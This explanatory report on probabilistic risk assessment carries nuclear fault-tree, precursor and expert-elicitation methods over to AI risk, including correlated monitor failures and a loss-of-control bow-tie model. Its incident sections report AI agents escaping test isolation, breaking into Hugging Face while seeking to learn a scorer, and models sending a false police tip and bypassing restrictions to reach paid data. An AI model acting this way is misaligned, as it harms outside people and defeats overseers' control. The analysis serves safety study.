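The company would expect to permanently lose a database once in 10,000 years in the first case and about once in 925 years in the second. If the monitors' misses were independent, adding a third monitor of the same kind would reduce the chance that every monitor misses a command from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. If all three shared a tenth of their misses, the chance would fall only from about 1 in 925 to 1 in 1,000. A different kind of safeguard, such as requiring a person to approve every deletion, would probably help more.

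Developers can measure this overlap by planting harmful commands. Out of 10,000 planted commands, two independent monitors of this quality would both miss about one, while two that share a tenth of their misses would both miss about 11. In real use, an attacker can make the shared fraction much larger by searching for a trick that fools both monitors.

### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

Analysts rarely know a tree's inputs exactly, so they give each one a probability distribution. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every input, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is, if the tree and the distributions are right.

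Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose core damage frequency lies, with 90% confidence, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. They use a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 times as high because it gives weight to the small chance that the plant is much more dangerous than it seems. The NRC compares the mean with its criteria for this reason, and because one number is easier to use than a distribution.

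The simulation also has to draw inputs together when they depend on the same unknown. Suppose the company in the earlier example doesn't know whether its monitors' shared model misses 1 harmful command in 1,000 or 19 in 1,000, and considers both equally likely. The average is still 1 in 100. But both monitors have the same miss rate, so the average chance that both miss a command is 1.8 in 10,000, even if their misses are independent at any given rate. A simulation that drew the two miss rates separately would give 1 in 10,000 and would also understate the uncertainty.

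### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, was the first comprehensive nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Regulators at the time concentrated on sudden breaks in large pipes. The study found that smaller breaks could contribute more to the risk, and that human error, common-cause failures and equipment outside the official safety systems also mattered.

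The NRC then commissioned a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. According to an NRC summary, they believed that the study greatly understated its error bounds, and found it so unclear that outside experts had trouble checking it. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the engineering firm Science Applications, Inc. compared this review with earlier ones by the electricity industry's research institute. The firm argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed with Lewis that the study understated its uncertainty, and judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

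In early 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimates reliable. The agency's history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), describes PRA as "dead" for two months. Then a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The 1975 study had found that small losses of coolant and operator error contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of risk assessment.

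Three Mile Island supported the study's account of which failures mattered. But one accident couldn't confirm the estimated total of 1 in 20,000, and it didn't resolve Lewis's criticism of the error bounds.

The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. A draft appeared in 1987, an outside committee reviewed it, and the final version came out in 1990. It reported ranges as well as averages, and panels of experts supplied many of the inputs. NUREG-1150 and industry studies showed the importance of station blackouts, in which a plant loses both the grid and its emergency generators. The tsunami caused a station blackout at Fukushima two decades later. The studies also found that the most important scenarios differed greatly from plant to plant.

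### Estimates against the record

Commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents in that time: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl, three at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, which implies about four over the same period. Analysts disagree about which accidents and reactors to include, and Siu and colleagues list published counts from 3 to 11.

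| Source | Basis | Core damage or core melt, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 accidents worldwide | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju | The same, counting Fukushima once | 1 in 2,500 |
| Rose and Sweeting | Core melts worldwide | 1 in 3,700 |
| Siu and colleagues | 1 accident in the United States | 1 in 3,800 |
| Siu and colleagues | Median of PRA estimates for 61 US reactors | 1 in 20,000 |
| Raju | Areva's PRA for its EPR reactor | 1 in 1.4 million |
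| Raju | Westinghouse's PRA for its AP1000 reactor | 1 in 2 million |

The lowest industry estimate is an accident rate of 1 in 10 million for Russian-designed reactors in India. Using a simple model with a constant accident rate, Raju calculates a probability of about 4 in 10²⁴ that the true rate is that low, given six accidents (counting Fukushima once).

Siu and colleagues reply that such comparisons treat all reactors as interchangeable. PRA estimates for US plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators have changed their plants after accidents and earlier PRAs. Treating components as interchangeable works much better. NRC studies found that the failure rates used in PRAs generally agreed with operating experience, because a pump in one plant is much like a pump in another.

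The choice of reactors makes a large difference. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the world's reactors would be expected to have had 0.76 core-damage accidents by 2012, and the chance of six or more would have been about 1 in 7,000. The worldwide record would be strong evidence against the estimate if the estimate covered all reactors, but it describes US reactors. Those had run for about 3,840 reactor-years with one such accident, and the chance of at least one at that rate would be 17%. The US record is therefore compatible with the US estimates but too short to confirm them. Siu and colleagues calculate that this record alone gives a 90% interval from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year.

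Raju's comparison has a similar weakness, because the accidents happened in older reactors and the manufacturers' figures are for new designs. Raju repeated the calculation with safety improving exponentially over time and differing between regions, and reached the same conclusion. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents, depending on the data they used, but a handful of accidents can't show much about a trend.

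Siu and colleagues also deny that a PRA predicts the future. They compare it to the odds for a pair of dice, where 7 is the most likely total but rolling a 12 doesn't prove the odds wrong. In their view, its main purpose is to support decisions about a particular plant, for example by estimating how much the core damage frequency would rise if the operator tested a piece of equipment less often. The estimates before and after the change come from the same model, so many of its errors cancel out. This is a good defence of using PRA to compare options, but a weaker one of using the total frequency to measure safety, as regulators also do when they compare it with numerical goals.

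The total can depend heavily on the modellers. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (2026), Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues compared PRAs for 11 Japanese reactors with PRAs for US reactors of the same generation. For accidents that start inside a running plant, the Japanese average was about 1 in 400,000 per reactor-year and the US average about 1 in 42,000. A separate facility for managing severe accidents, one major addition after Fukushima, only about halves the Japanese figure. They conclude that the gap also appears to reflect differences in failure data and modelling choices, and they warn against reading a low figure as a direct measure of safety.

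### From reactors to AI

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published an early fault tree for AI catastrophe in 2017. Its top event was a catastrophe caused by an AI that had become far more intelligent than humans by repeatedly improving itself. The causes included features of the AI and failures by the people developing it, and the diagram showed where intervention might reduce the risk. Language-model agents did not exist yet, so Barrett and Baum based the structure on published arguments about superintelligence. They offered the tree as a basis for later calculations.

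*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* presents a more general procedure, with a spreadsheet to guide assessors. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts and combine their failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. Assessors therefore trace chains of events from a model's abilities to harm in society, and estimate probabilities only to the nearest order of magnitude.

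Assessors first record the version of the system, its tools and its safeguards, and choose a period to assess, such as one or five years. They then go through a list of features in four groups: capabilities, specialist knowledge, the system's access and tools, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each feature at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible. They look for harm from competence, such as a well-planned cyberattack, and from incompetence, such as bad decisions in running a power plant. They write each possibility as a chain of steps, working forward from the system and backward from the harm.

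Assessors next rate how severe and how likely the outcome is. Severity has six levels, from at least one death to at least 500 million, with equivalents for financial and other kinds of damage. Likelihood has nine levels, most of which span a factor of ten. To find the likelihood level, assessors estimate the probability of each step in the chain given the steps before it, then multiply these probabilities. A standard table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. More thorough versions add scenarios in which two features combine, or in which harm grows as it spreads through society.

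Suppose assessors consider an attack that would kill at least 40,000 people. They estimate a 2% chance that a capable group tries it within a year, a 30% chance that the group gets past the model's safety filter, and a 10% chance that the attack then succeeds. The product is 6 in 10,000, which gives a risk level of 5. The framework's example of evidence for the filter step is a test in which attackers got past a filter 30% of the time. But if that is the success rate of a single attempt, a group that makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of getting through at least once. The product then becomes about 2 in 1,000, and the risk level rises to 6. No comparable test supports the 2% and 10% estimates.

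When several people assess the same system, they first make separate estimates, then discuss large differences and keep the highest estimate that remains. The spreadsheet produces a report card with the highest risk level for each group of features and for the system as a whole. This keeps the worst scenario visible but doesn't account for the number of scenarios, whereas a nuclear PRA would add up their probabilities. If ten separate attacks each had a probability of 6 in 10,000, the probability of at least one would be about 6 in 1,000, which is one likelihood level higher, but the report card would still show a 5.

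The examples meant to help assessors judge small probabilities also need checking. The framework uses rolling a double six three times in a row as an example of an event with odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The actual odds are about 1 in 47,000, two levels lower on its scale.

### A bow-tie model of loss of control

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right, with the feared event in the middle. A model from June 2026 uses this design to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It has six threats on the left, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The probability of each path is the threat's starting probability multiplied by the failure probabilities of its barriers. The table shows the most likely value for each input and the resulting products.

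| Threat | Starting probability | Barriers and their chance of failing | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 15% | Containment 60%, limits on computing power 40%, alignment methods 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | Safety tests 50%, international rules 55%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.0% |
| Deception about goals | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment methods 45% | 2.7% |
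| Permanently fixed bad values | 12% | Oversight 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment methods 45% | 1.5% |
| Disabled shutdown | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, spare off-switches 60%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.2% |
| Deliberate misuse | 10% | Access control 45%, international rules 55% | 2.5% |

The paths' probabilities add up to 12.4%. Misuse has the lowest starting probability but makes the second-largest contribution, because the modellers gave it two barriers and gave the other threats three. To account for uncertainty, they assigned every input a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values, and ran 1,000 simulations. The median result was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

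That interval is far too narrow. The simulation drew the inputs independently, so high values for some tended to cancel low values for others. But a mistaken view of how hard AI is to control would probably push many inputs in the same direction. When the modellers moved only the six starting probabilities together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. The formula gives 4.3% with every input at its lowest value and 30% with every input at its highest.

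The model also assumes that the barriers on each path fail independently, but an AI that can hide its goals from monitoring may also be able to fake its training results. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the total from the most likely inputs would be 38% instead of 12.4%. The modellers acknowledge that they may have underestimated correlated failures.

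The right side of the diagram has six consequences, from collapsing infrastructure to human extinction, each with its own barriers and a severity between 7 and 10. The model multiplies each severity by the probability of that consequence and adds the results, for a score of 1.85. The score is low mainly because the formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor the sum would be about 14, which is above the top of the ten-point severity scale because the model adds up consequences that can happen together. The modellers read 1.85 as the average severity if humans do lose control, and conclude that the barriers would prevent most of the harm, but the score is not evidence that the outcome would be mild.

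### Measured and assumed inputs

The inputs to the bow-tie model come from expert surveys, books and reports. For many of the barriers, the modellers say in their notes that they inferred the number and that no direct quotation supports it. They based the 60% failure rate for containment partly on informal role-playing games in which one person, playing an AI, tried to persuade another to release it. They also based some inputs on published estimates of the overall risk, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for catastrophe from unaligned AI. The modellers cite the agreement between their result and expert estimates as support, but some of that agreement arises because they used such estimates as inputs.

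Nuclear PRAs contain assumptions too, especially about human error and extreme natural events. Analysts based some early frequencies for initiating events on expert judgement, and Siu and colleagues report that these estimates were higher than later data showed. Analysts could correct them because reactors kept running and operators kept reporting disturbances.

Some AI inputs can be corrected in the same way, including the failure rates of filters, monitors and backups, and the overlap between two monitors. Company logs can also show how often agents attempt forbidden actions, although they miss attempts that no monitor recognises.

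No comparable count exists for the chance that a future system will hide its goals, that governments will enforce limits on computing power, or that people could regain control after losing it. In the bow-tie model, the six starting probabilities affect the result more than any group of barriers the modellers tested, and all six are assumptions. Better measurements of filters and monitors would make individual branches more accurate, but most of the uncertainty in the total would remain.

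## Near misses as evidence

A precursor is a real event that would have become an accident if further safeguards had failed. Precursors are much more common than accidents, so analysts can use them to compare a risk model with experience before an accident happens. In 1978, the Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study recommended studying them. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

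### Scoring an event

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how reviewers compare the failure reports that US nuclear plants must file with a list of criteria and discard about 85% of them. For each remaining report, an analyst takes the plant's event trees and fault trees, marks whatever failed as failed, and leaves the other safeguards at their usual failure probabilities. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage.

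Sometimes staff find a broken safeguard before it is needed. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

The table applies both calculations to the example plant from the section on fault trees, which loses grid power once in 20 years and has two emergency generators.

| Event | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Grid power fails, and both generators start | 1.2 in 100,000 |
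| Grid power fails, and one generator does not start | 4.1 in 10,000 |
| Grid power fails, and neither generator starts | 1 in 10 |
| Grid power stays on, but one generator is broken for a month | 1.7 in a million (increase) |

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. All four events in the table meet the lower cut-off, but only the loss of both generators is a significant precursor. For events such as reactor shutdowns, the NRC uses a higher cut-off at some plants to exclude routine cases.

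The scores depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about shared causes. The second row assumes that the two generators fail independently. If a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables both, the probability rises from 4.1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and the event becomes significant.

### Davis-Besse

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In early 2002, workers found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaked coolant had eaten a cavity into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

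The lining held, so there was no accident. If it had burst, coolant would have poured out and emergency pumps would have replaced it, first with water from a tank and then by recirculating the water that collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. But debris could have clogged the screen over the sump, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating the water. The damaged lid made it more likely that the plant would need the sump and the pumps, so the analysts assessed all of these faults together.

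They estimated that the faults had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. At that rate, about one accident would be expected among 170 plants in this condition. The increase is about 120 times the yearly core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000 typical of PRAs for US reactors. Too few reactor lids have ever been in such a state to count how often the lining bursts, so that part of the estimate had to rely on engineering analysis.

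### From near misses to an accident rate

Adding up the conditional probabilities of all observed precursors gives the number of accidents one would have expected from them. Dividing by the years of operation gives a rate:

accident frequency ≈ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / reactor-years

Suppose 100 reactors run for a year and have one precursor at 1 in 1,000, five at 1 in 10,000 and twenty at 1 in 100,000. These probabilities sum to 0.0017, and dividing by 100 reactor-years gives an estimated frequency of about 1 in 59,000 per reactor-year. The worst event accounts for more than half of the total. Real data are similarly uneven. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018), Davis-Besse accounted for about 21% of the total risk from 295 precursors over 20 years.

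The program's first study searched about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) gives the resulting estimate as 1 severe accident in about 430 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate fell to 1 in about 6,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the drop partly to more reliable systems and added protection.

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) used near misses, or precursors, to estimate the rate of core damage in US reactors from 1980 onwards. The estimate was about 1 in 17,000 reactor-years, with an 80% interval from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 12,500. Those reactors had run for 3,440 reactor-years without core damage, so counting accidents alone would give only an upper bound of about 1 in 1,150. The precursors give a much more precise estimate, provided that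 the conditional probability of core damage assigned to each one is right.

Those probabilities come from the same kind of model that the estimate is supposed to check. If the fault trees understate common-cause failures, both the PRA's total and the precursor estimate will be too low and may still agree. Precursors can test a model's assumptions about how often pipes leak and generators fail, but they don't show whether the remaining safeguards would have worked.

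Events that the model doesn't cover are also informative. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its models had not captured 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

Adding up scores can also count the same risk twice. In the example plant, the true chance of core damage after a loss of grid power is 1.2 in 100,000, and most such losses receive that score. But in about 1 case in 125, one generator fails and the event scores 41 in 100,000. In about 1 case in 8,600, both fail, and the event scores 1 in 10, or 1 if the core is damaged. The average score is therefore 3.7 in 100,000, about three times the true chance. It is too high because the score for an ordinary loss of power already includes the chance that the generators will fail. Wheatley and colleagues make a similar point about Three Mile Island, which counts as a full accident in the NRC's analysis even though the stuck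 valve might have closed.

Other features of the program lower the estimate. The NRC counts at most one year of any fault when it scores an event. Yet between 2008 and 2017, 99 precursors involved faulty equipment or similar conditions, and 24 of these had lasted at least a decade. Plants also don't usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has several.

The NRC once compared the summed precursors with the core damage frequencies from PRAs, but in its 2017 report it calls such comparisons inappropriate. It uses the sum to look for trends instead. Sattison warns that the program's early reports can't show a trend reliably because the program changed its selection rules and models too often.

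### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking ability with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have. They were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

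*Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes the damage known at the time, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) gives later details. The table combines these accounts.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Failed |
| Isolation of agents from one another | Failed |
| Response to early warnings | Failed. A team noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on July 5 did not know about the agents' message board. |
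| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not running on these tests |
| Instructions and filters from public products | Not in place |
| The agents' own restraint | Some agents refused to take part, but about 700 joined |
| Hugging Face's access controls | Partly held. They blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but agents obtained 136 keys. |
| Hugging Face's intrusion detection | Worked within days |
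| Protection of public models and software | Held, as far as Hugging Face could tell |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Late. The alert that exposed the attack came on July 19, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. |

Several of these failures had common causes. By choosing to test with reduced safeguards, OpenAI removed the filters and the monitoring at once. Both kinds of isolation depended on the same internal service.

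To calculate a conditional probability, an analyst must first choose the accident. Nuclear analysts have a standard one, core damage, but the break-in could have led to many kinds of harm. Suppose the accident is tampered software reaching Hugging Face's users. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities that the agents would have tried this, that the protections on published software would have failed, and that nobody would have noticed in time. If the first two could each be anywhere from 1% to 50%, and the third from 10% to 50%, the product lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 8. On the NRC's scale, this ranges from a minor precursor to an event worse than Davis-Besse.

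Neither OpenAI's nor Hugging Face's account gives such a probability, and the independent investigation could not supply one either. Greenblatt (2026) notes that the investigation's agreed scope left out both the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the break-in. Hugging Face's finding of no tampering is reassuring, but it does not show how close the agents came. Dubach adds that finding no mass copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data left the company.

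AI developers can repeat an event, which nuclear engineers could not do with the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. A developer can restart an agent from a saved point, change one condition and see what it does. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often its model attacks infrastructure, and found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. After Anthropic's own models attacked real systems during hacking exercises, the company edited a record of one case to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Hundreds of such repeats would give a frequency for one branch of the event tree, although models may behave differently if they recognise the repeat as a test.

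Repeats are less useful for judging safeguards that developers have adjusted since the event. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitor for its investigation, so success on this incident is weak evidence of the chance of catching a different one. Repeats also can't show how quickly another company's staff would have responded.

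### Unintended actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, had a form for tips, and the model submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" nearby. Other models exploited software flaws on outside servers or bypassed restrictions to reach paid data.

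The first barrier, the model's instructions, prohibited creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. Monitoring also failed. Anthropic found the tip in its logs only on September 28, ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). A spam filter did stop the tip before it reached detectives, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports.

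A conditional probability is easier to estimate here. If the accident is that detectives question an innocent person, an analyst needs the chance that the filter lets such a message through, that detectives act on it, and that they fail to see it is invented. Sending several hundred similar messages through a copy of the filter would measure how often it lets them through. The other two chances would require judgement, though detectives might well have become suspicious, because the web page contained no description for anyone to match. The result would be of little use for estimating the risk of catastrophe, because it would measure the risk of a wrongful police inquiry, and the failure of Anthropic's monitoring could matter in much more dangerous settings.

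Estimating a rate from such events also requires a measure of exposure, and Anthropic has published some totals. Defense One (2026) reports that an audit in July covered 141,006 evaluations and found three incidents in which models reached the internet, or about 1 in 47,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four incidents, or about 1 in 120 million transcripts. Neither rate is very informative, because all four incidents occurred in evaluations by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The relevant count is the number of times a model had such a connection, which may be far smaller than either total.

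### Who reports

Critics of near-miss data can object that companies choose which events to look for and which to disclose. Suppose two AI developers each have 20 serious near misses a year. One searches its logs thoroughly and publishes 18, while the other publishes two. The more careful company would appear nine times as dangerous. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about events that affected someone outside the company, because a company can keep quiet about incidents in which its own safeguards stopped an agent. The public record would then contain too few precursors, and they would be unusually severe.

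Nuclear reporting has stronger protection against underreporting. US law specifies which events plants must report, in a standard format. The NRC permanently stations inspectors at every plant, so they can readily discover an omission, and the penalties are severe. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". The NRC can therefore treat a quiet year as evidence that few reportable events occurred.

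Outside investigators of AI incidents have less access. OpenAI let METR's team examine about 1,300 agent transcripts, but could remove non-public information from the published report. METR also acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by a concern that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions. Stricter reporting rules would help only if someone could detect the incidents that companies left out.

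METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehaviour. These investigations would establish which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An analyst would need both facts to calculate a conditional probability. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it also suggests narrower ones that could establish the basic facts sooner.

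## Expert judgement in place of data

Event trees, fault trees and precursor scores require a probability for every step, but some steps have no data from which to estimate one. Analysts then use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' probability estimates. The structure matters because specialists often disagree by a factor of ten or more, and most are overconfident.

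### Procedures from nuclear safety

A nuclear plant has to withstand strong earthquakes that may occur less than once in 10,000 years, but seismometers have existed for little more than a century. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the US electricity industry's research institute each used panels of experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at plants in the eastern United States. The two studies' average estimates for the same sites differed widely. In the Livermore study, one expert's model of ground shaking raised the average far above what the other panellists' models implied.

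The sponsors of the two studies set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its own procedure in 1997. The committee concluded that most of the pitfalls in such studies came from how analysts ran them rather than from the seismology. Under its procedure, some experts supply data and others argue for a particular model. A separate group of evaluators must set aside their own preferences and weight every credible model. They aim for a distribution that covers the full range of defensible views, and don't need to reach a consensus. Independent reviewers follow the work throughout.

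SSHAC studies come in four levels, from one analyst reading the literature to a panel of evaluators led by a facilitator. The larger ones take years. The NRC relied on studies of the second-highest level when it had US plants reassess their earthquake hazard after Fukushima.

The Delphi method is a cheaper way to collect expert judgement. Experts answer separately and anonymously, which keeps senior or forceful members from dominating. They then see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s, and nuclear engineers later used it to compile failure rates for electrical equipment. In an early RAND experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple US arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether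 the later estimates were more accurate.

### Weighting experts by accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for checking how well calibrated experts are. Alongside the real questions, experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, they give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the highest value.

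The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored did. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight. In the invented example below, three experts with equal information scores estimate the yearly probability of an accident.

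| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration score | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 79% | 0.1% |
| B | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 21% | 1% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 10% |

A simple average of the estimates is 3.7%, and the median is 1%. Cooke's method gives 0.29% because it assigns almost no weight to expert C, whose 90% ranges missed half of the true answers. If A and C had swapped estimates, the weighted result would be 8.1%, while the average and the median would stay the same.

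Experts are often poorly calibrated. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies with 320 experts, and about seven in ten scored below 0.05 on calibration, which means chance was an unlikely explanation for their misses. Weighted panels usually did better than unweighted ones on test questions that the analysts had held back. But weighting works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. That is plausible when both sets of questions are about how radioactive plumes spread, but much less certain when the real question is about an event that has never happened.

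### SaferAI's method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) presents a six-step method that adapts expert elicitation to AI. The team, mostly from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

**Choosing scenarios.** The modellers combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations. Attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states. The modellers keep a few combinations that are realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI.

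To estimate the yearly damage in each scenario, the modellers multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They divide the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then estimate the chance of success at each stage, given success at the previous one.

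The baseline is the yearly damage criminals would do without AI. If 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 4% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, the baseline is $40 million a year. Real baselines draw on police reports, security companies and case studies, and the modellers warned that the sources for several of their own figures were weak.

An outside expert reviews each baseline. To test this review, the modellers falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, but the test was easy because the reviewer knew that some values might be false and one change cut a probability from 90% to 25%. The reviewer called the other two only "a little high". One of these had been raised from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%.

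The modellers need a measurable indicator of how capable an AI system is. They use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because these are cheap to run on every new model. A suitable benchmark must be relevant to the attack, have tasks that can be ranked by difficulty, and be too hard for current models to complete.

To estimate the effect of AI, experts consider a hypothetical model that can reliably solve one benchmark task and everything easier, but nothing harder. They estimate each factor for attackers who have full use of that model, and repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For every estimate, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. They answer alone, discuss their differences, and answer again, without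 having to agree.

Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in the total. If AI raises the number of groups in the example to 120, the attempts per group to 60, the success rate to 6% and the damage per successful attempt to $220,000, the yearly total rises from $40 million to $95 million, although no factor grows by more than half.

The modellers turn each expert's answers into probability distributions and combine them in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw takes the values for all the factors from one randomly chosen expert, so that person's optimism or pessimism affects every factor. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors, while another thinks it changes nothing. Half the draws then show a 16-fold increase and half show no change, for an average multiplier of 8.5. If the simulation instead chose an expert separately for each factor, the average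 would be only 5.1.

Every expert has an equal chance of being picked. The panel does some calibration exercises as training, but unlike Cooke, the modellers don't weight the experts by their test scores.

### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried the elicitation step separately. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has already tricked an employee of a large company into giving it access. Experts estimated the chance that the group then develops and installs malicious software. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI.

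The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took on each puzzle, a rough measure of difficulty. The pilot used five puzzles whose fastest times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

Of 20 invited experts, seven completed the two-hour online workshop. The researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The remaining experts estimated that the language models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%. They estimated that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

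Much of that spread came from a difference between two discussion groups. The table shows the estimates for the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model this capable. Group B thought that neat puzzles reveal little about real attacks, which involve many connected problems. Discussion brought the members of each group closer to agreement, but the two groups settled on different answers. With only one group, the researchers would have seen a near-consensus on either 58% or 33%.

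Murray and colleagues point out that more hacking puzzles would not settle this disagreement, because the two groups interpreted the puzzles differently. An experiment comparing attackers with and without AI would address it more directly. The experts also made different assumptions about the victim's defences, the time available and whether the model could solve a puzzle every time. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle, and some felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

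### Nine cyberattack models

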